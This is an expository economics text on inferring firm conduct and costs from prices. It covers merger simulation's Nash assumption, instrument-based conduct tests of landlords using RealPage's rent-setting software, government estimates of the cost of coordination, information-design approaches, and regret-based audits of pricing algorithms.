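The estimated weights varied widely between pairs of airlines. American and Delta, which met on 855 routes in early 2007, had a weight of 0.856, close to joint profit maximization. American and JetBlue met on only 84 routes and had a weight of 0.064, so Nash pricing describes that pair fairly well.

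Ciliberto and Williams estimated demand and supply together, so their demand estimates also changed with the assumed conduct. The gap in costs therefore reflects both the different demand estimates and the different markup formula. The gap is a bias only if the flexible model is right, and that model assumes that coordination depends only on the number of shared routes. Some evidence from outside the model supports it. Airlines that shared more routes charged more similar fares, and their fares varied less over time, both of which are consistent with collusion.

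### Why merger analysts assume Nash anyway

Merger analysts usually treat Nash pricing as a maintained hypothesis, an assumption they hold fixed while studying something else. To simulate a merger, they must assume something about firms' current conduct, and Matsumura and Otani point out that conduct is rarely identifiable without detailed cost data or special knowledge of the industry. Any alternative to Nash would usually be just as untested, and it would require the analyst to specify which firms coordinate and how much.

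Assuming Nash pricing also isolates the loss of competition between the merging firms, which is what the merger review is about. If the firms already coordinate, a merger removes less competition, so assuming Nash can exaggerate its effect. In the duopoly, the analyst predicts that a merger will raise the price from 1.925 to 2.107. If each firm already weighted the other's profit half as much as its own, the price would rise only to 2.043, and if they fully colluded, it would not rise at all. An authority that mainly wants to avoid approving harmful mergers may prefer to overestimate the effect. In markets with more firms, however, the model would leave out any increase in coordination that the merger makes possible.

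The assumption is most reasonable when evidence from outside the model supports it, as with the cereal margins that matched Nash pricing. In *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework*, Hong, Kim and Kim (2025) found no sign of collusion among South Korean instant noodle makers, although the competition authority had suspected them. In the Korean car market, their test favored a model in which each company maximizes the joint profit of all its brands over models in which each brand is priced separately or companies collude. Nash pricing can thus describe a market well only if the analyst also knows who sets prices together.

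It is a poor starting point when conduct is the question, as when landlords stand accused of coordinating rents through shared software.

Firms can also depart from Nash pricing without colluding. Dearing and colleagues studied marijuana shops in Washington State from 2014 to 2017, soon after legalization, and found that a rule of charging twice marginal cost fit their prices better than Nash pricing did. Under that rule, the tax rate that maximized the state's revenue in 2016 would have been 38 percent, almost exactly the 37 percent it charged. Other assumptions about conduct led to different rates.

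## Testing the assumption with instruments: US rent-setting software

The Boston simulation uses demand estimates from Calder-Wang and Kim, who tested whether landlords with the same pricing software set rents independently, as Nash pricing assumes, or as if they were maximizing their joint profit. Their data follow thousands of buildings for years, and changes in the competition around each building can serve as instruments.

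### Rents, occupancy and software from 2005 to 2019

The rents come from a commercial database whose provider surveys owners and managers about asking rents and occupancy for each type of apartment. The database covers 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas, or about 80 percent of the apartments in large buildings in those areas.

No public register lists the landlords who use pricing software, so Calder-Wang and Kim inferred who used it from archived lists on an industry website, the software companies' press releases, and management companies' social media pages. They assumed that companies that adopted the software kept using it. For 2019 they counted 2.42 million apartments, close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's disclosures.

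The two dominant products were YieldStar, sold by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), sold by Rainmaker. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but said in 2024 that neither system had access to the other's database.

One weakness is that the database names each building's management company only as of 2019. If a company that used the software took over a building in 2015, the study wrongly counts the building as a user in earlier years. According to the study, this makes coordination harder to detect, because its model then predicts higher coordinated markups for those years than any real coordination could have produced.

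In 2009, during the recession, landlords who used the software charged about 4 percent less than non-users with comparable buildings. By 2015 they charged nearly 3 percent more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Coordination alone would not have lowered rents in a recession, so the software apparently helped landlords react to the market.

Differences between neighborhoods were also modest. In neighborhoods where YieldStar's share of apartments was ten percentage points higher, its users charged about 0.4 percent more and had an occupancy rate 0.4 points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7 percent and 0.6 points.

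*Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2023), an early draft without a conduct test, found that average rents were higher in markets with more software users. It suggested that either the software coordinated rents or landlords had set rents badly before adopting it. Many managers tried to keep their buildings nearly full, which can mean charging too little. The 2026 version argues that correcting this mistake would raise both rents and occupancy as more buildings adopted software, but occupancy fell. The conduct test tries to rule out the remaining alternative to coordination, higher costs in neighborhoods with more adopters.

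### Demand, ownership and cost in ten cities

The test covers Atlanta, Charlotte, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, Portland, San Diego, Seattle and Washington, D.C. Calder-Wang and Kim started with the largest rental markets and dropped those without reliable property tax records. They left out New York because of its rent regulation. They added Seattle and Charlotte because many landlords there used the software and were facing lawsuits over it. The ten cities are therefore not a random sample. Landlords using the software had 12 percent of the database's apartments in Minneapolis and 56 percent in Seattle.

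The demand estimates do not rely on any assumption about how landlords compete, so the elasticities do not depend on the outcome of the test. Demand is much less elastic for all the buildings in the database together (−1.30) than for a typical building (−3.26), so landlords could gain by coordinating. But 79 percent of the tenants who leave a building choose a rental outside the database, which limits the gain.

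In the ownership matrix, the entry for two apartments with different owners who use the same software is $\tau$, a weight between 0 and 1. Each owner maximizes only its own profit if $\tau = 0$, while all users of the same software maximize their joint profit if $\tau = 1$.

Software users and non-users give no weight to each other's profits, so the first-order conditions separate into two groups. We can therefore infer the users' costs without knowing how non-users set their rents. This is useful because non-users may not have been pricing optimally.

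Ownership alone gives landlords little market power in these cities. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Seattle scores 61 if we count each owner as a separate firm. If we count all users of the same software as one firm, it scores 2,796, well above the 1,800 at which the US Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated.

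The study also needs a model of cost, because it has to separate unusual costs from those it can explain. It assumes that the marginal cost of letting apartment type $j$ in year $t$ is

$$c_{jt} = \delta_j + \frac{\kappa}{(1 + \epsilon - o_{jt})^2} + \omega_{jt}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is a permanent part of cost that differs between buildings, $o_{jt}$ is the occupancy rate, and $\omega_{jt}$ is the leftover cost. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the formula finite when a building is full. The middle term is nearly flat at low occupancy and rises steeply near capacity. Without $\epsilon$, it would be 25 times as large at 99 percent occupancy as at 95 percent.

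This makes it harder to blame high rents on high costs when occupancy is low. If users in a neighborhood charge more and have more empty apartments, the formula predicts that their marginal cost is lower.

### The test in two neighborhoods

In an invented example of the test, two neighborhoods are alike except that landlords using one pricing program have 20 percent of the market in the first and a third in the second. Each landlord has a tiny market share, demand is plain logit, and the price coefficient is −0.0025.

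A landlord acting alone then has a markup of 1/0.0025, or 400 dollars, in both neighborhoods. If the users maximize joint profit, their markup is 400 dollars divided by one minus their combined share, which is 500 dollars in the first neighborhood and 600 in the second. The table shows the costs a researcher would infer in four situations, with the first neighborhood's figure first.

| What is true | Observed rents (dollars) | Inferred costs, own-profit model | Inferred costs, joint-profit model |
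| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users coordinate, and cost is 1,000 in both neighborhoods | 1,500 and 1,600 | 1,100 and 1,200 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Users compete, and cost is 1,000 in both | 1,400 and 1,400 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 900 and 800 |
| Users coordinate, cost is 1,000 in both, but the researcher uses a price coefficient of −0.005 | 1,500 and 1,600 | 1,300 and 1,400 | 1,250 and 1,300 |
| Users compete, and cost is 1,000 in the first but 1,100 in the second | 1,400 and 1,500 | 1,000 and 1,100 | 900 and 900 |

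Both models fit the rents perfectly in every situation. But suppose we know that the number of software users nearby is unrelated to a landlord's cost. Then the right model should give the same cost in both neighborhoods. When users coordinate, the joint-profit model does this, while the own-profit model gives a cost 100 dollars higher where there are more users.

The number of nearby users is the instrument in this example. Calder-Wang and Kim build theirs from the measures they used to estimate demand, which describe how closely competing apartments resemble each one. Their test, which follows a method that Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson developed in 2021 to study competition among cereal makers, has five steps:

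1. Infer each user's marginal cost twice, once from the own-profit model and once from the joint-profit model.
2. For each set of costs, remove the permanent building differences and the effect of occupancy. What remains is the leftover cost, $\omega_{jt}$.
3. Calculate how much the two models' markups differ for each apartment type, and predict this difference from the instruments. Call the prediction $g_{jt}$.
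4. For each model, multiply the leftover cost by $g_{jt}$, average over all $N$ observations and square the result:

$$Q = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j,t}\omega_{jt}\,g_{jt}\Big)^2$$

5. Subtract the joint-profit model's $Q$ from the own-profit model's $Q$, and divide by the standard error of the difference.

The third step uses a predicted markup difference because the actual difference depends partly on costs. If an apartment's cost rises unexpectedly, its rent rises and its share falls, which changes the markup that each model implies. Leftover costs could then be correlated with the actual markup difference even under the right model.

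In the first situation in the table, the two models' markups differ by 100 dollars in one neighborhood and 200 in the other, which is 50 dollars below and above the average difference. The own-profit model's leftover costs are also 50 dollars below and above their average, so the product of the two deviations averages 2,500. For the joint-profit model, that average is zero. The statistic is therefore positive, which favors coordination. A negative statistic favors competition, and a value between −1.96 and 1.96 means the data do not distinguish the two models at the usual 5 percent level.

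### What the test found

For 2009 to 2017, Calder-Wang and Kim report statistics of 2.67 for LRO users and 2.93 for RealPage users, both of which favor full coordination over independent pricing. The table in the same version of the study gives lower values, 2.21 and 2.82, which are also above 1.96. For all users of the merged company in 2018 and 2019, the statistic is 1.48, which is inconclusive.

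They also tried smaller values of the weight $\tau$. These are some of the results from their tables:

| Users tested | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.97 | 2.71 | 2.21 |
| RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 2.82 |
| All users of the merged company, 2018–2019 | 3.85 | 2.96 | 1.48 |
| LRO users with RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 0.46 |

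After the merger, the data favor partial coordination over none, but not clearly full coordination. The paper describes this as consistent with RealPage not yet having integrated the two systems. The last row tests whether users of the two products coordinated with each other before the merger. All of its values are below 1.96, so there is no significant evidence that they did. But one value, 1.92, is only just below that threshold, so the test does not show that the two groups competed either.

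Landlords with the same management company might coordinate even without software. Counting each management company as a single owner lowered the statistics for full coordination to 2.14 for LRO and 2.21 for RealPage.

The LRO result is fragile. The standard errors come from only 50 random resamplings of the management companies, and a standard error from 50 draws is uncertain by about 10 percent. If the true standard error were 13 percent larger, the LRO statistic of 2.21 would no longer be significant. The RealPage statistic of 2.82 would still be significant after the same increase.

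### What 25 dollars a month means

In 2019, the joint-profit markup averaged $24.90 a month more than the own-profit markup, or about 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. The difference was $13.60 in 2009, when fewer landlords used the software.

Both markups are calculated at the observed rents, so 24.90 dollars is also the difference between the inferred costs. It does not directly measure how far rents would fall if coordination ended. In the logit duopoly with a cost of 1, the two models' markups at the cartel's price differ by 0.531, but the price would fall by only 0.452 if the firms began to compete. The paper nevertheless calls its figure a likely lower bound, because non-users respond to coordination by raising their own rents. This argument is plausible for the cost to all renters, but it does not guarantee that the rents users charge would fall by at least 24.90 dollars.

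The paper estimates a national total by multiplying the 24.90-dollar markup by 4.2 million apartments, and reports 105 million dollars a month, or 1.5 billion a year. But twelve months at 105 million dollars come to 1.26 billion, so the annual figure is about a fifth too high. The calculation also applies a markup from ten cities in 2019 to a nationwide count of users in 2023.

Calder-Wang and Kim gave a larger figure, $53 a month, in their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. In the paper, that figure applies to a hypothetical case in which all customers of the merged company coordinate fully. The test was inconclusive for this case.

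### Why they did not estimate the weight

The paper gives two reasons for comparing fixed values of $\tau$ instead of estimating it from the data. First, an estimate would be directly sensitive to mistakes in the demand model or the cost function. Second, the goal was to learn whether the software's users maximize joint or individual profit, and a weight between 0 and 1 does not correspond to any specific theory of how landlords behave.

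In 1999, Corts gave another reason to distrust such estimates. A conduct parameter measures how a markup responds to changes in demand, which can be very different from how large the markup is. For example, suppose $Q$ identical apartments rent for $2{,}500 - 10Q$ dollars each, and each costs 500 dollars to supply. A perfect cartel lets 100 of them at 1,500 dollars. If demand rises to $2{,}700 - 10Q$ for one year, the cartel would earn most by charging 1,600 dollars. But the higher demand also makes it more tempting for members to undercut each other, so they may only be able to sustain a rent of 1,500 dollars, at which they let 120 apartments.

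The rent has stayed the same while the quantity has risen by a fifth. A researcher who assumes constant marginal cost would estimate a conduct parameter of 0, which means perfect competition, and a cost of 1,500 dollars, three times the true cost.

Comparing two models does not solve this problem. Here the competitive model implies a cost of 1,500 dollars in both years, while the cartel model implies 500 dollars in the first year and 300 in the second. If the researcher knows that costs did not change, the test favors the competitive model. A static test can therefore miss coordination that depends on fear of retaliation. In this example the error makes coordination harder to detect, so it would not explain the positive results for RealPage and LRO.

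A test that compares two models can give the right answer even when both are partly wrong. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this relative test, which checks which model fits better, with an absolute test of whether a single model fits. With enough data, the absolute test will reject even the right model of conduct if the demand estimates are wrong. Duarte and colleagues compare the absolute test to proof beyond reasonable doubt and the relative test to a preponderance of the evidence.

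In the two-neighborhood table, for example, if the researcher doubles the price coefficient by mistake, neither model gives equal costs in the two neighborhoods. But the costs differ by 50 dollars under the joint-profit model and 100 dollars under the own-profit model, so the comparison still correctly favors coordination. An absolute test with enough data would reject both models.

### Weak instruments and wrong costs

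The comparison is informative only if the instruments predict different markups under the two models. If software users had the same combined share in both neighborhoods, each model would imply equal costs in both, and the test could not distinguish between the models.

When Duarte and colleagues tested who sets the retail price of yogurt, some commonly used instruments were so weak that the test had almost no chance of rejecting a wrong model. With strong instruments, the test supported a model in which manufacturers set the retail price.

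Weak instruments usually make a test inconclusive, but they can also make it reject too often. Duarte and colleagues find that with two to nine instruments, the test falsely rejects at most 2.5 percentage points more often than intended. With one instrument, or with many, it can falsely reject far more often than intended. They propose a statistic that measures whether the instruments are strong enough for this kind of test.

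Calder-Wang and Kim do not report that statistic. They report that their instruments strongly predict rents, but the test requires instruments that predict markups differently under each model. They also combine all their instruments into one prediction, which leaves the test with a single instrument, and false rejections can be frequent in that case. Duarte and colleagues recommend testing with each source of variation separately and drawing a conclusion only if all the strong ones support it. This would be a useful check on the RealPage result.

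The difference to be detected is also small. At an elasticity of −3.26, the own-profit markup on the average rent in 2019 is about 550 dollars, and coordination adds only 25 dollars. If the demand model's markups were wrong by the same amount for every building, the permanent building term would absorb the error. But if the error varied with the instruments, an error of 5 percent of the markup could be as large as the difference due to coordination.

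A wrong cost function can be more damaging than a wrong price coefficient. In the last row of the two-neighborhood table, landlords compete, but their costs are 100 dollars higher in the neighborhood with more software users. The joint-profit model implies equal costs in both neighborhoods, so the test selects it with high confidence even though it is wrong.

Permanent cost differences of this kind would not affect the actual study, again because of the building term, but changes over time could. Developers may build where they expect demand to grow, which could already bias the demand estimates. Existing landlords in those areas would also give up more future rent by signing a lease now, so their shadow costs would rise along with the number of close competitors. The cost function includes current occupancy but not expected demand, so that increase would end up in the leftover cost.

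### Coordination without an agreement

A positive statistic means only that joint profit maximization fits the data better than individual profit maximization. In their conference slides, Calder-Wang and Kim caution that their result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

Suppose buildings A and B use software that ignores competitors, and their past rents have moved exactly together. As in the earlier calculation, both programs would settle at 1,750 dollars, which is also the rent that maximizes joint profit. A test would favor the joint-profit model, although each program was designed to maximize one owner's profit and the owners had not agreed to anything. The test also cannot distinguish this case from two others that Calder-Wang and Kim mention: software that underestimates elasticity for other statistical reasons, and software explicitly programmed to maximize joint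 profit.

The distinction is central to the court cases. Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024. *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data* (McQuade, 2025) describes the government's case that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which RealPage used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government also alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to set prices, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. These claims concern data sharing and agreements, which the conduct test does not measure.

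In November 2025, the Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' non-public data to generate recommendations, and RealPage would remove features that limit rent cuts. In February 2026, lawsuits by state attorneys general and lawsuits against other software companies were still in progress.

Joseph Harrington has argued on theoretical grounds that a software company might not coordinate its customers' rents, because recommending rents above the competitive level could discourage landlords from adopting its product. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordination becomes more profitable as more landlords join, so it could help the company demonstrate the product's value and keep existing customers. Both effects are possible, and their study does not measure either.

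The evidence from the 2017 merger, which seems to offer a more direct test, can't be counted in favor of coordination. If users of the same software coordinate, rents should have risen most where YieldStar and LRO had each had many customers. The paper reports no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. It acknowledges that this would also be expected if the software had never coordinated rents, but attributes the result to the lack of integration between the two systems, which the government's complaint also describes as separate.

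### What the result means for the Boston benchmark

Baek and colleagues take their demand estimates from this research but assume Nash pricing for every Boston rental. The two choices are logically consistent, because the demand estimates do not depend on an assumption about landlords' conduct and the test did not cover Boston. But the study that supplied the estimates is also evidence that landlords in similar markets depart from Nash pricing.

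Coordination among software users would probably change the Boston benchmark only slightly. A rough check assumes identical rentals with plain logit demand, an observed rent of 2,000 dollars, a calibrated shadow cost of 1,700 dollars, and 10 percent of households choosing the outside option. About 10 percent of US rentals use RealPage's software. If the same were true in Boston and all of those landlords maximized joint profit, their markup would be about 330 dollars instead of 300. Their true shadow cost would then be about 1,670 dollars, so the calibration would overstate it by about 30 dollars. The gap between the observed rent and the monopoly benchmark is about 500 dollars.

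Mispricing by landlords without the software could matter more. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords' markups were 49 percent too high from 2009 to 2011, then 21 percent too low until 2015 and 29 percent too low from 2016 to 2019. If the 29 percent figure applied to Boston, a non-user's actual markup on the 2,000-dollar apartment would be 213 dollars, and the shadow cost would be 1,787 dollars instead of 1,700.

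The competitive rent would then be about 2,087 dollars. A 4 percent increase in that apartment's rent would count as supracompetitive in the simulation, although it would only bring the rent to what an independent, profit-maximizing owner would charge. Increases of 10 percent or more would still put the rent above the competitive level, but by less than the simulation shows.

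## Costs under other assumptions: coordination, unknown information and plausible ranges

The shadow costs in the Boston simulation depend on the assumptions that each landlord sets rents independently and knows the demand for its apartments. An economist who doubts either assumption can replace it and infer different costs from the same rents.

### Assuming that landlords already coordinate

In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated how much coordination through RealPage's software cost American renters. It assumed that landlords using the same program were already maximizing their joint profit, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research. It then inferred the landlords' costs and computed the lower rents they would charge if they acted independently.

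The calculation starts with the elasticity facing all users of a program as a group. To approximate it, CEA took two elasticities from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings together, and drew a straight line between them:

$$\varepsilon = -4.79 + 2.86\,s$$

Here $s$ is the program's share of apartments, counting only buildings with ten or more units.

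Suppose a program has 20 percent of the apartments in a city and the rent is 2,000 dollars. The group's elasticity is about −4.22, so the first-order condition gives a cost of 2,000 × (1 − 1/4.22), or 1,526 dollars. Assuming independent pricing would have given a cost of 1,582 dollars. To find the rent under independent pricing, we keep the cost at 1,526 dollars and use the elasticity of a single building, which gives 1,526 / (1 − 1/4.79), or 1,928 dollars. Coordination therefore costs the tenant 72 dollars a month, or 3.6 percent of the rent.

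CEA did this for each metropolitan area, using software shares and rents for 2023. The average cost was 70 dollars a month, or 4 percent of rent, and it exceeded 100 dollars in six large metropolitan areas. The national total was 3.8 billion dollars a year. Because the rent index had only one figure per area, CEA also had to assume that users of RealPage's two programs, YieldStar (now called AIRM) and LRO, had the same average cost in each area.

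The percentage depends only on the elasticities and the program's share, so the calculation would find a cost of coordination in every city where the program has customers, even if those customers had never coordinated. The Boston calibration, by contrast, would classify the observed rents as competitive even if landlords had colluded.

CEA also acknowledges as a weakness that its elasticities do not change with the rent. This would cause a large error in the market with buildings A and B. At the joint-profit rent of 1,750 dollars, the method correctly infers a cost of 1,000 dollars. But A's own elasticity at that rent is −4.67, and holding it constant gives an independent rent of about 1,273 dollars, well below the true Nash rent of 1,500. Demand in that market becomes less elastic as rents fall, so competition would not push them down that far. The error is smaller when the gap between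 the coordinated and independent rents is small. With plain logit demand and many small landlords, the cost of coordination in the 2,000-dollar example would be 57 dollars instead of 72.

### Why 70 dollars and not 25

Calder-Wang and Kim put the average difference in markups at about 25 dollars a month in 2019, or 1.4 percent of rent. The government's figure is much higher, at 70 dollars, or 4 percent. Rising rents don't explain the gap, since the government's numbers imply an average rent of roughly 1,750 dollars, slightly less than the 2019 average in Calder-Wang and Kim's ten cities. The change in Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates doesn't explain it either. With the 2026 elasticities of −3.26 and −1.30, the cost of coordination in the example would rise from 72 to 121 dollars.

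Part of the gap arises because CEA estimates how far rents would fall, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim compare two markups at the observed rents. In the example, the two markups differ by 57 dollars, which implies a rent reduction of 72 dollars under constant elasticity.

A larger part seems to come from the group's elasticity. In Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model, only 21 percent of the tenants who leave a building move to another one in the database. If a fifth of the buildings in the database use a program, a user's departing tenants move to the program's other users about 4 percent of the time. At the average 2019 rent of 1,798 dollars, joint profit maximization would then raise the markup by about 24 dollars, almost exactly what Calder-Wang and Kim report. A straight line between the elasticities of −3.26 and −1.30 instead implies that the other users gain 12 percent of the departing tenants,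 and the markup would rise by about 75 dollars.

These two results should be closer together. If buildings are similar, the 21 percent figure implies an elasticity of about −2.6 for all buildings together, not −1.30. The gap may arise because −1.30 expresses the lost tenants as a percentage of all renters in the area, including those outside the database. If the same is true of the −1.93 in the 2024 version, the government's method overstates how much landlords gain by coordinating.

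Like Calder-Wang and Kim, CEA calls its national total a likely lower bound because it leaves out rent increases by landlords without the software. Including those increases would not correct any error in the estimated amount per apartment.

### When landlords are unsure of demand

Pricing software can also raise rents by giving landlords better information. Suppose the number 100 in the demand equations for A and B varies between 90 and 110 from year to year, and both owners, whose costs are 1,000 dollars, must set rents before they know it. If they know only the average, they charge 1,500 dollars every year. If a program gives them perfect forecasts, they charge 1,583 dollars in the strongest years and 1,417 in the weakest. In the strongest years, tenants pay 83 dollars more than they would have without the program, even though the owners do not coordinate.

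An outsider who sees the rents but not the forecasts cannot infer a single cost. If both buildings charge $p$ and both owners expect the number in the demand equation to be $a$, the first-order condition gives a cost of

$$1.5\,p - 12.5\,a$$

At a rent of 1,500 dollars, the cost is 1,125 dollars if the owners expected 90, and 875 dollars if they expected 110.

*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to RealPage. It recovers the set of marginal costs that could explain the observed rents, whatever landlords knew when setting them. Two of its authors, Calder-Wang and Kim, had assumed complete information in an earlier conduct test. According to a November 2026 summary on Igami's website, existing conduct tests of that kind do not allow for uncertainty about demand, so they cannot show whether software only informs landlords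 or also helps them collude.

To avoid guessing what each landlord knew, the study uses the Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept that Bergemann and Morris developed. In this concept, a hypothetical mediator knows demand and privately recommends a rent to each landlord. The recommendations form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no landlord, knowing only its own recommendation and how the mediator chooses recommendations, could expect to earn more by charging a different rent. Each recommendation must therefore be in that landlord's individual interest, which need not be true of RealPage's recommendations.

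Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why this covers every possible information structure, that is, every pattern of who knows what. Whatever landlords know, a mediator could recommend the same rents they would set in equilibrium. Conversely, if a mediator's recommendations form an equilibrium, we can treat each recommendation as the landlord's private information. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris note that a finite list of "obedience constraints" defines these equilibria, so researchers do not have to examine information structures one by one.

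The study also imposes a "mean-preserving contraction" constraint. This term generally describes forecasts that are right on average and vary no more than the thing they predict. The owners of A and B may expect demand of 110 in a year when it turns out to be 100, but they can't expect 110 every year if average demand is 100.

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on what we assume about information. Demand is at its average of 100 both in a year before the owners adopt the software and in a year after. The rent rises from 1,500 to 1,600 dollars between those years.

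| What the owners may have expected | Cost before (dollars) | Cost after (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 100 in both years | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Anything from 90 to 110 in both years | 875 to 1,125 | 1,025 to 1,275 |
| Anything from 90 to 110 before, exactly 100 after | 875 to 1,125 | 1,150 |

In the second row, the two ranges overlap, so a change in the owners' forecasts could explain the whole increase without any change in cost or conduct. In the third row, the ranges do not overlap, so if the software told the owners exactly what demand would be, either their costs rose by at least 25 dollars or they stopped maximizing their individual profits.

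The study's preliminary results also depend on what it assumes landlords knew. Igami reports that information sharing alone can explain the rent increase under the weakest assumption. With the added assumption that landlords in the affected neighborhoods had complete information, the test indicates a "potential departure from unilateral profit maximization".

The first result does not show that landlords competed. In the invented example, two owners with costs of 1,000 dollars who knew demand exactly would also have raised the rent to 1,600 dollars if each had started valuing the other's profit half as much as its own. Someone who allows any forecasts from 90 to 110 cannot tell whether the rent rose for this reason or because the owners' information changed.

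A rent that no information structure can explain would be stronger evidence, but not necessarily of collusion. In their January 2026 abstract, Calder-Wang and colleagues describe such rents as requiring "dynamic punishment strategies", in which firms retaliate against price cuts. Landlords in the Boston simulation also reach rents above the Nash level, but they do so because they misjudge how sensitive tenants are to rent. A Bayes correlated equilibrium allows landlords to be uncertain but assumes they correctly interpret what they know, so this mistake could also put rents outside the range the equilibrium allows. A mistake in the researcher's demand model could have the same effect.

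It is also unclear whether better information raises rents on average. In the example with perfect forecasts, the average rent stays at 1,500 dollars. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that sharing occupancy data can lower average rents, because a landlord who can see that a competitor has many empty apartments will cut its rent, and the competitor will respond. The paper compares this to a shop that offers discounts to customers who live near its rival, forcing the rival to match them. Two of the authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

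### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a way to audit pricing algorithms without knowing the sellers' exact costs. The auditor assesses each seller separately and passes it if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its competitors and customers did.

The audit measures this by regret, which is the extra profit per period that the seller could have earned by charging different prices. It considers each price separately. For example, if the seller often charged 0.60, the auditor asks how much more it would have earned by charging 0.55, or any other single price, on all those occasions. Adding up the best improvement for each price gives the calibrated regret at an assumed cost $c$:

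$$R(c) = \sum_p \max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,p_t = p}\big[(q-c)\,x_t(q) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in period $t$, and $x_t(q)$ is the quantity it would have sold in that period at price $q$.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one price throughout, but this can miss collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognize buyers who value the products little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as a rival with which it colludes. No single price would have earned more, so the simpler test finds no regret. The seller does have calibrated regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

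The audit allows sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district, for instance, may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the pattern of prices over time approaches a correlated equilibrium. The audit and the RealPage study therefore use closely related definitions of competitive pricing, but the audit can apply its definition to a single seller.

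To estimate regret, the auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at other prices. The refined audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) requires a record of each price, the resulting sales and the probability with which the algorithm chose that price. The auditor can then treat random variation in the seller's own prices as an experiment. For a price that the algorithm had no chance of choosing, the auditor pessimistically assumes that sales would have been as high as at the next lower price it might have chosen. A landlord who never varied the rent would therefore fail the audit, because the record could not show that other rents would have been less profitable.

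The auditor then computes the regret at every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. The seller passes if this lowest regret, plus a margin for statistical error, is below a threshold.

### A seller that passes at the wrong cost

The 2025 paper by Hartline and colleagues shows that the choice of cost range can decide the result. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. In the most profitable equilibrium, the sellers charge 0.50 and 0.55. The researchers gave each seller its true cost and a simple learning program, and in most runs the programs ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65.

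We can calculate the first seller's regret directly if the two sellers always charge those prices. Prices can change only in steps of 0.05.

| Assumed cost | Profit at 0.60 | Most profitable price | Profit at that price | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (true) | 0.1694 | 0.50 | 0.1755 | 0.0061 |
| 0.20 | 0.1355 | 0.55 | 0.1361 | 0.0006 |
| 0.30 | 0.1016 | 0.60 | 0.1016 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.0678 | 0.65 | 0.0722 | 0.0044 |

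For any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31, no other price would have earned more than 0.60. The usual Nash inversion gives a cost of 0.26, in the middle of this range.

The audit's own estimates are higher, partly because the program kept experimenting and the auditor has to estimate demand. The estimated regret is about 0.012 if the seller's cost is 0.1 and 0.003 if it is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails the audit if the auditor knows that the cost is close to 0.1, but passes if 0.3 is also plausible.

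The seller in this example did not lie about its cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside software companies to record the costs that sellers enter. Otherwise, a regulator would have to investigate which costs are reasonable in that market.

Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, because a seller that prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good pricing algorithms are widely available and so a rule requiring low regret would not be a heavy burden. But Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates suggest that many landlords without pricing software charged too little to maximize their own profits. If the auditor knew their costs, those landlords might fail even though their low rents benefited tenants.

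The audit also needs a lot of data. The 2025 paper gives a formula for the number of periods that guarantees a reliable result. In the example, which has 19 possible prices, the formula would require about 70 billion periods for a threshold of 0.006 and 95 percent confidence, even if the seller chose every price equally often. This is a worst-case figure, and the simulation used only a million periods. Still, the paper describes the method as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales, and landlords change rents far less often.

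Researchers can also infer costs by assuming that sellers have low regret, meaning that no fixed price would have earned them systematically higher profits. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, did this for the largest sellers of used smartphones on Swappa, an online marketplace. The sellers' inferred marginal costs were 56 to 90 dollars below the prices on centralized resale platforms, and their average markups were 21 to 51 dollars per phone.

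Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for markets with many independent sellers, since collusion is a greater concern where only a few compete. If the sellers were colluding, the method could overstate their costs, as the Nash inversion does.

### Four inferences from one rent

We can compare the methods by applying them to A and B when both charge 1,750 dollars and demand is at its average of 100.

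| Method | Assumption about the owners | Inferred cost (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash inversion | They act separately and know demand | 1,375 |
| The government's calculation | They maximize joint profit and know demand | 1,000 |
| Any information | They act separately and may have expected anything from 90 to 110 | 1,250 to 1,500 |
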